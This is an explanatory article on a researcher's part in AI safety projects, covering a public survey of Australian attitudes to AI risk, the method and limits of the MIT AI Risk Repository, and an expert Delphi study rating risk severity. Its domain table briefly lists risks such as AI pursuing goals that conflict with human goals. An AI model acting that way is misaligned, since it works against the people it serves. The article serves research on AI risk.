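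That doubt also applies to her essay. She had assumed that people would be more willing to work on AI safety if they understood it better, and a survey like this could have helped test that assumption.

Grundy then collected questions from similar organisations' surveys and grouped them by theme. She wrote an invented finding under each question in her draft, such as 74% of people rating a service "very helpful". The staff could then say whether such a result would affect any decision, and reword the question if it wouldn't. This is a good habit because surveys easily fill up with questions whose answers nobody will use.

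The plan was to send weekly invitations to people who had recently used a service, and yearly invitations to everyone who might have used one in the past 12 months. The yearly round would show whether the help had led to anything. The survey also asked people what would have happened without the service. Their answers would be guesses, since there was no comparison group of similar people who had received no help. Grundy warned that people with a good experience may be more likely to respond, and said she wouldn't call herself an expert in impact evaluation.

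Her job was to build and test the survey, plan how to distribute it and write code that would turn new responses into a report, but not to collect the data. AI Safety Support shut down in 2023, for reasons she said had nothing to do with the project. There are no known results, but the guide and its templates survive, which one reader called "kind of a plug and play" system.

AI safety was probably a small part of Grundy's year. She took six months off, apparently also in 2023, to walk the 4,265-kilometre Pacific Crest Trail from Mexico to Canada. She had worried that the break would set her career back, but later wrote on the forum that it had advanced it.

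### The Survey Assessing Risks from AI

One of the jobs Grundy had mentioned in her essay was surveying public attitudes. Ready Research did this a year later with the University of Queensland, running the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) between 18 January and 5 February 2024. The EA Infrastructure Fund paid for this too.

The 1,141 respondents were adults from a commercial online panel, with quotas for gender, age group and state or territory. The team then adjusted the answers by multilevel regression with poststratification. This method uses a statistical model to estimate the answer for each type of person, such as women in their thirties with a degree in Victoria, and then weights each type by its number in the census:

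population estimate = Σ(Nⱼ × pⱼ) / ΣNⱼ

Here Nⱼ is the number of people of type j in the population and pⱼ is the estimated share of them who agree. Unlike SCRUB's matching, the adjustment included education, but it can't correct for differences between people who join survey panels and otherwise similar people who don't.

The main result, as Noetel and colleagues put it in their newspaper article, was that 80% agreed that preventing catastrophic risks from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The team's briefing describes the question more narrowly, as about the risk of human extinction. Two-thirds would support a six-month pause in AI development. Yet about four in ten supported developing AI, and only three in ten opposed it.

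When the team posted the results on the EA Forum, one reader worried that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt. A member of the team replied that he didn't know whether people would have answered differently if the questions had made the costs of each policy more obvious.

The 2025 round, which surveyed 933 Australians, did ask about trade-offs. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reported that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These results make it less likely that people gave their 2024 answers just to sound careful. But the wording of the question about delay may have led some respondents to assume that the risk is 5%.

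No known source credits Grundy with work on SARA, although it came from her group, used her kind of method and involved her usual colleagues. Noetel, Saeri and Jess Graham wrote the article on the 2024 survey, and Noetel alone wrote the one on 2025. MIT's staff profile *Jess Graham* credits Graham with co-authoring a representative survey of Australians about AI, which is almost certainly SARA. The team told a forum reader that the project had taken three people about two weeks of full-time work. Those three were probably Noetel, Saeri and Graham, though Grundy could have helped informally.

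## Building the AI Risk Repository

Two published lists of AI risks can both include "privacy", but one may mean a model leaking personal details from its training data and the other government surveillance. Lists can also give different names to the same problem. Slattery and colleagues built the AI Risk Repository to clear up this confusion. It collects risks from published frameworks and classifies them using two taxonomies (systems of categories).

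Because of this confusion, a company can publish a safety plan that addresses only a few risks, and an outside evaluator has no full list to check it against. Most earlier overviews were narrative reviews, in which authors choose what to read without a systematic search. The few systematic ones covered only particular kinds of AI, such as generative AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the new review.

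### Finding the frameworks

The team registered its plan in April 2024. On 4 April it searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers, which host papers that journals haven't yet reviewed. To qualify, a document had to propose its own structured classification of AI risks and apply to more than one industry and place. The team excluded papers about a single category of risk, and those about sources of risk or how to assess it. It added both exclusions after registering the plan and disclosed the change, but this left some room to choose documents in light of the results.

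The searches and early expert suggestions produced 17,288 records, too many to read. Two reviewers independently marked titles and abstracts as relevant or irrelevant, while a program called ASReview learned from their decisions and moved the most promising papers to the front of the queue. They planned to stop once four conditions held:

1. They had found all four papers they already knew to be important.
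2. They had screened at least twice as many records as the estimated number of relevant ones.
3. They had screened more than 10% of the records.
4. The last 50 records had all been irrelevant.

The first condition failed because one of the four papers was several thousand places down the queue, which the team blamed on a bug. When the reviewers switched to a different learning model, the paper appeared among the first two records. They then rechecked some of the records they had rejected. The switch probably also helped them find other papers that the first model had ranked too low, but the team noticed the problem only because it already knew about the missing paper. Nobody screened the remaining 9,343 records.

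The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations, and nine from experts. All 31 documents added since then came from recommendations by experts and the public, so the database search accounts for only 21 of the current 74. The repository's coverage therefore depends heavily on who knows about the project and makes suggestions. By March 2025 the team had accepted 22 of 44 recommendations, but it accepted only nine of the next 78. This may be because few eligible frameworks are left, or because newer suggestions fit the criteria less well.

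### Extracting and sorting the risks

Five team members copied the risks into a spreadsheet, with the original wording and page number, so that users could check each entry against its source. They worked individually and met to settle problems. They tried to record what was written in each framework without guessing what its authors might have meant.

The team then used best-fit framework synthesis. It chose an existing classification, sorted risks into it, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories worked. This is quicker than building a classification from scratch, but the starting framework influences the result. The team ended up with two taxonomies because some frameworks explained how risks arise and others described the resulting harms, and neither kind of category could replace the other.

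The causal taxonomy started from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of how AI could become dangerous. After three rounds of revision, it asked three questions about each risk:

| Factor | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human, AI or other |
| Intent | Is it an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional, unintentional or other |
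| Timing | When does it occur? | Before deployment, after deployment or other |

Deployment here means that end users, not just developers, are using the system. "Other" covers unclear cases and those that fit more than one answer. For entity, "Other" now also covers risks that arise when people and AI interact.

The domain taxonomy started from a 2022 classification of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. Their six areas had no good place for many risks to do with AI system safety, attacks on AI systems, competition between developers or weak governance. The revised version has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

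| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
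| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals that conflict with ours; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

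The first release had 23 subdomains. The team later added multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another.

One entry in the database is about AI systems that violate people's privacy when they gather personal information, process it or infer new facts from it. The team used this as an example of intent coded as "other", because the infringement could be deliberate or accidental. Under the definitions, the entity is AI and the subdomain is loss of privacy. Timing is harder to code because a system may collect data before deployment and draw conclusions about its users afterwards. "Other" seems best, but another coder could reasonably choose "after deployment".

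Users can filter by both taxonomies at once, for example to find only intentional forms of discrimination. In the 2025 version, the most common combination of causal factors was a human causing harm intentionally after deployment (18% of risks), followed by AI causing harm unintentionally after deployment (15%).

### From 777 risks to 1,725

The first release, in August 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 frameworks. By March 2025 there were 1,612 from 65 documents. The journal *Patterns* published the current version of the paper on 30 March 2026, with 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The causal shares changed only modestly, except for entity:

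| How frameworks presented the risks | August 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 51% | 42% |
| Caused by humans | 34% | 38% |
| Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| Before deployment | 10% | 13% |
| After deployment | 65% | 62% |

In 2024, Slattery and colleagues reported that frameworks presented most risks as caused by AI, but this is no longer true. The new documents probably explain part of the change, but the definition of "other" also became broader, and that category's share rose from 15% to 21%.

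AI system safety was the most widely covered domain in the first release, appearing in 76% of documents. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 73%, and discrimination and toxicity in 71%. Misinformation appeared in 44% and human-computer interaction in 41%.

The average framework covered seven of the 23 subdomains, and none covered more than 16. In 2026 the average was eight of 24. The best argument for the repository is that anyone relying on a single framework would typically miss about two-thirds of the subdomains.

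### What the counts leave out

The repository contains fewer than 1,725 different risks, although the *Patterns* paper calls its 1,725 entries "distinct" at one point. The total includes both broad categories, such as "privacy risks", and the subcategories within them. A risk described in ten frameworks produces ten entries. Three related papers led by Weidinger each count separately. The total also includes 87 entries that the team decided didn't meet its definition of a risk.

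The number of mentions also doesn't measure how likely or severe a risk is. Authors may include a risk because it is serious, because it is easy to study or because it appeared on an earlier list. AI welfare appears in only 3% of frameworks and multi-agent risks in 7%, perhaps only because few people had thought about them when the frameworks came out. Slattery and colleagues accept that the database doesn't capture likelihood, severity or how risks interact, and they recommend that later research assess how likely and severe the risks are.

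The coding also depends on judgement. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could belong under misinformation or malicious actors, but the coder had to choose one. Such choices affect the reported shares.

Later additions had even fewer checks. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), a single author has done the extraction and coding since version 2. If the team kept to this, one person handled each of the roughly 950 entries added after the first release, which is more than half the total. Grundy's diet review was more careful at this step, since two people did the extraction.

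The team concedes that having two people do the extraction and coding would reduce errors, and that it hasn't tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way. It publishes its data and a record of which documents it accepted and rejected, which lets others find mistakes but doesn't show how common those mistakes are.

The frameworks themselves are another weakness. Of the 65 documents in the 2025 version, 25 didn't explain their methods in any detail and only eight explicitly defined risk. Putting them in one database makes them easier to compare but doesn't add evidence for their claims.

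### Asking experts how bad the risks are

The team addressed severity in its Delphi study of June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the repository's 24 subdomains in three rounds from September to November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw the group's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed every round.

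For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of the five levels, the expected severity is:

severity = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

An expert who gave the levels 10%, 20%, 30%, 20% and 20% would therefore rate the risk at 3.2. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

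The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These were the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
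|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentrated power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and three of the risks in the table.

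The results confirm that how often a risk is mentioned is a poor guide to how much experts fear it. Competitive dynamics made up only 1% of the risks in the repository's first release and appeared in 12% of its documents, but tied for the highest severity. Lack of robustness was the most common subdomain, with 9% of risks, but was not in the top five.

The probabilities deserve much less confidence. A loss of US$100 billion is a far lower threshold than a million deaths, so the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is not a 21.5% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also warn against reading the results as the chance of at least one catastrophe, which they didn't ask about. The order of the top five means little, since their severity scores differ by at most 0.05.

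The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and they rated only risks in their own areas. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but their definitions of catastrophe were stricter, with one requiring 800 million deaths.

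The study also doesn't fix some of the repository's problems. It gives one rating to "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers both national weapons programmes and lone criminals using ordinary AI tools. It didn't test whether different coders would sort the entries the same way. Its severity scale didn't include harm to AI systems, so the low ratings for AI welfare don't show that the experts thought it unimportant.

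Grundy's known connection to the study is that it used the categories she had helped to develop. She is not a co-author, and there is no evidence that she took part as an expert. The paper doesn't thank her by name, but some participants stayed anonymous, so this doesn't completely rule her out.

### Who uses it

Credo AI, which makes tools for AI governance, is the clearest example of a company using the repository. In a testimonial on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, its head of AI, Ian Eisenberg, says the repository gave the company a starting point for its own risk taxonomy. The company also used the project's separate taxonomy of mitigations to organise its controls. Eisenberg's account is specific but not independent, since he is also an author of the expert study. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded that study and reviewed its design, which shows interest from a large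 company but not that the bank uses the repository.

The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm involving AI and classifies them using both taxonomies. Simon Mylius, a researcher at the Initiative, produced the classifications automatically. They could help show which predicted harms are already happening, but they depend on which incidents people report and how well the automated classification works.

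The evidence for government use is less specific. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that governments use its work to map policy and inform risk assessments, but does not name any. It also mentions talks at two US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed assessment, cite the project's work. These talks and citations show that the work has reached policymakers, but not that it has changed a decision.

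### Grundy's part in the work

Grundy remained third author in the *Patterns* version. Its contribution statement credits her with helping to conceive the project, design the method, collect the data and analyse it. Only Slattery and Saeri are also credited with all four. Slattery, Saeri and Noetel wrote the first draft, and all the authors reviewed and edited the paper.

This is good evidence that she did a substantial part of the research, but it doesn't show which two people screened the records, which three coded the risks or which entries she worked on. The 2024 paper has a plain-language summary and suggestions for readers with only two or ten minutes. These are much like the help for newcomers she had asked for in her essay, but no source says they were her idea.

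Because the date she left the project is unknown, it is unclear how much she contributed to the versions that followed the first release.
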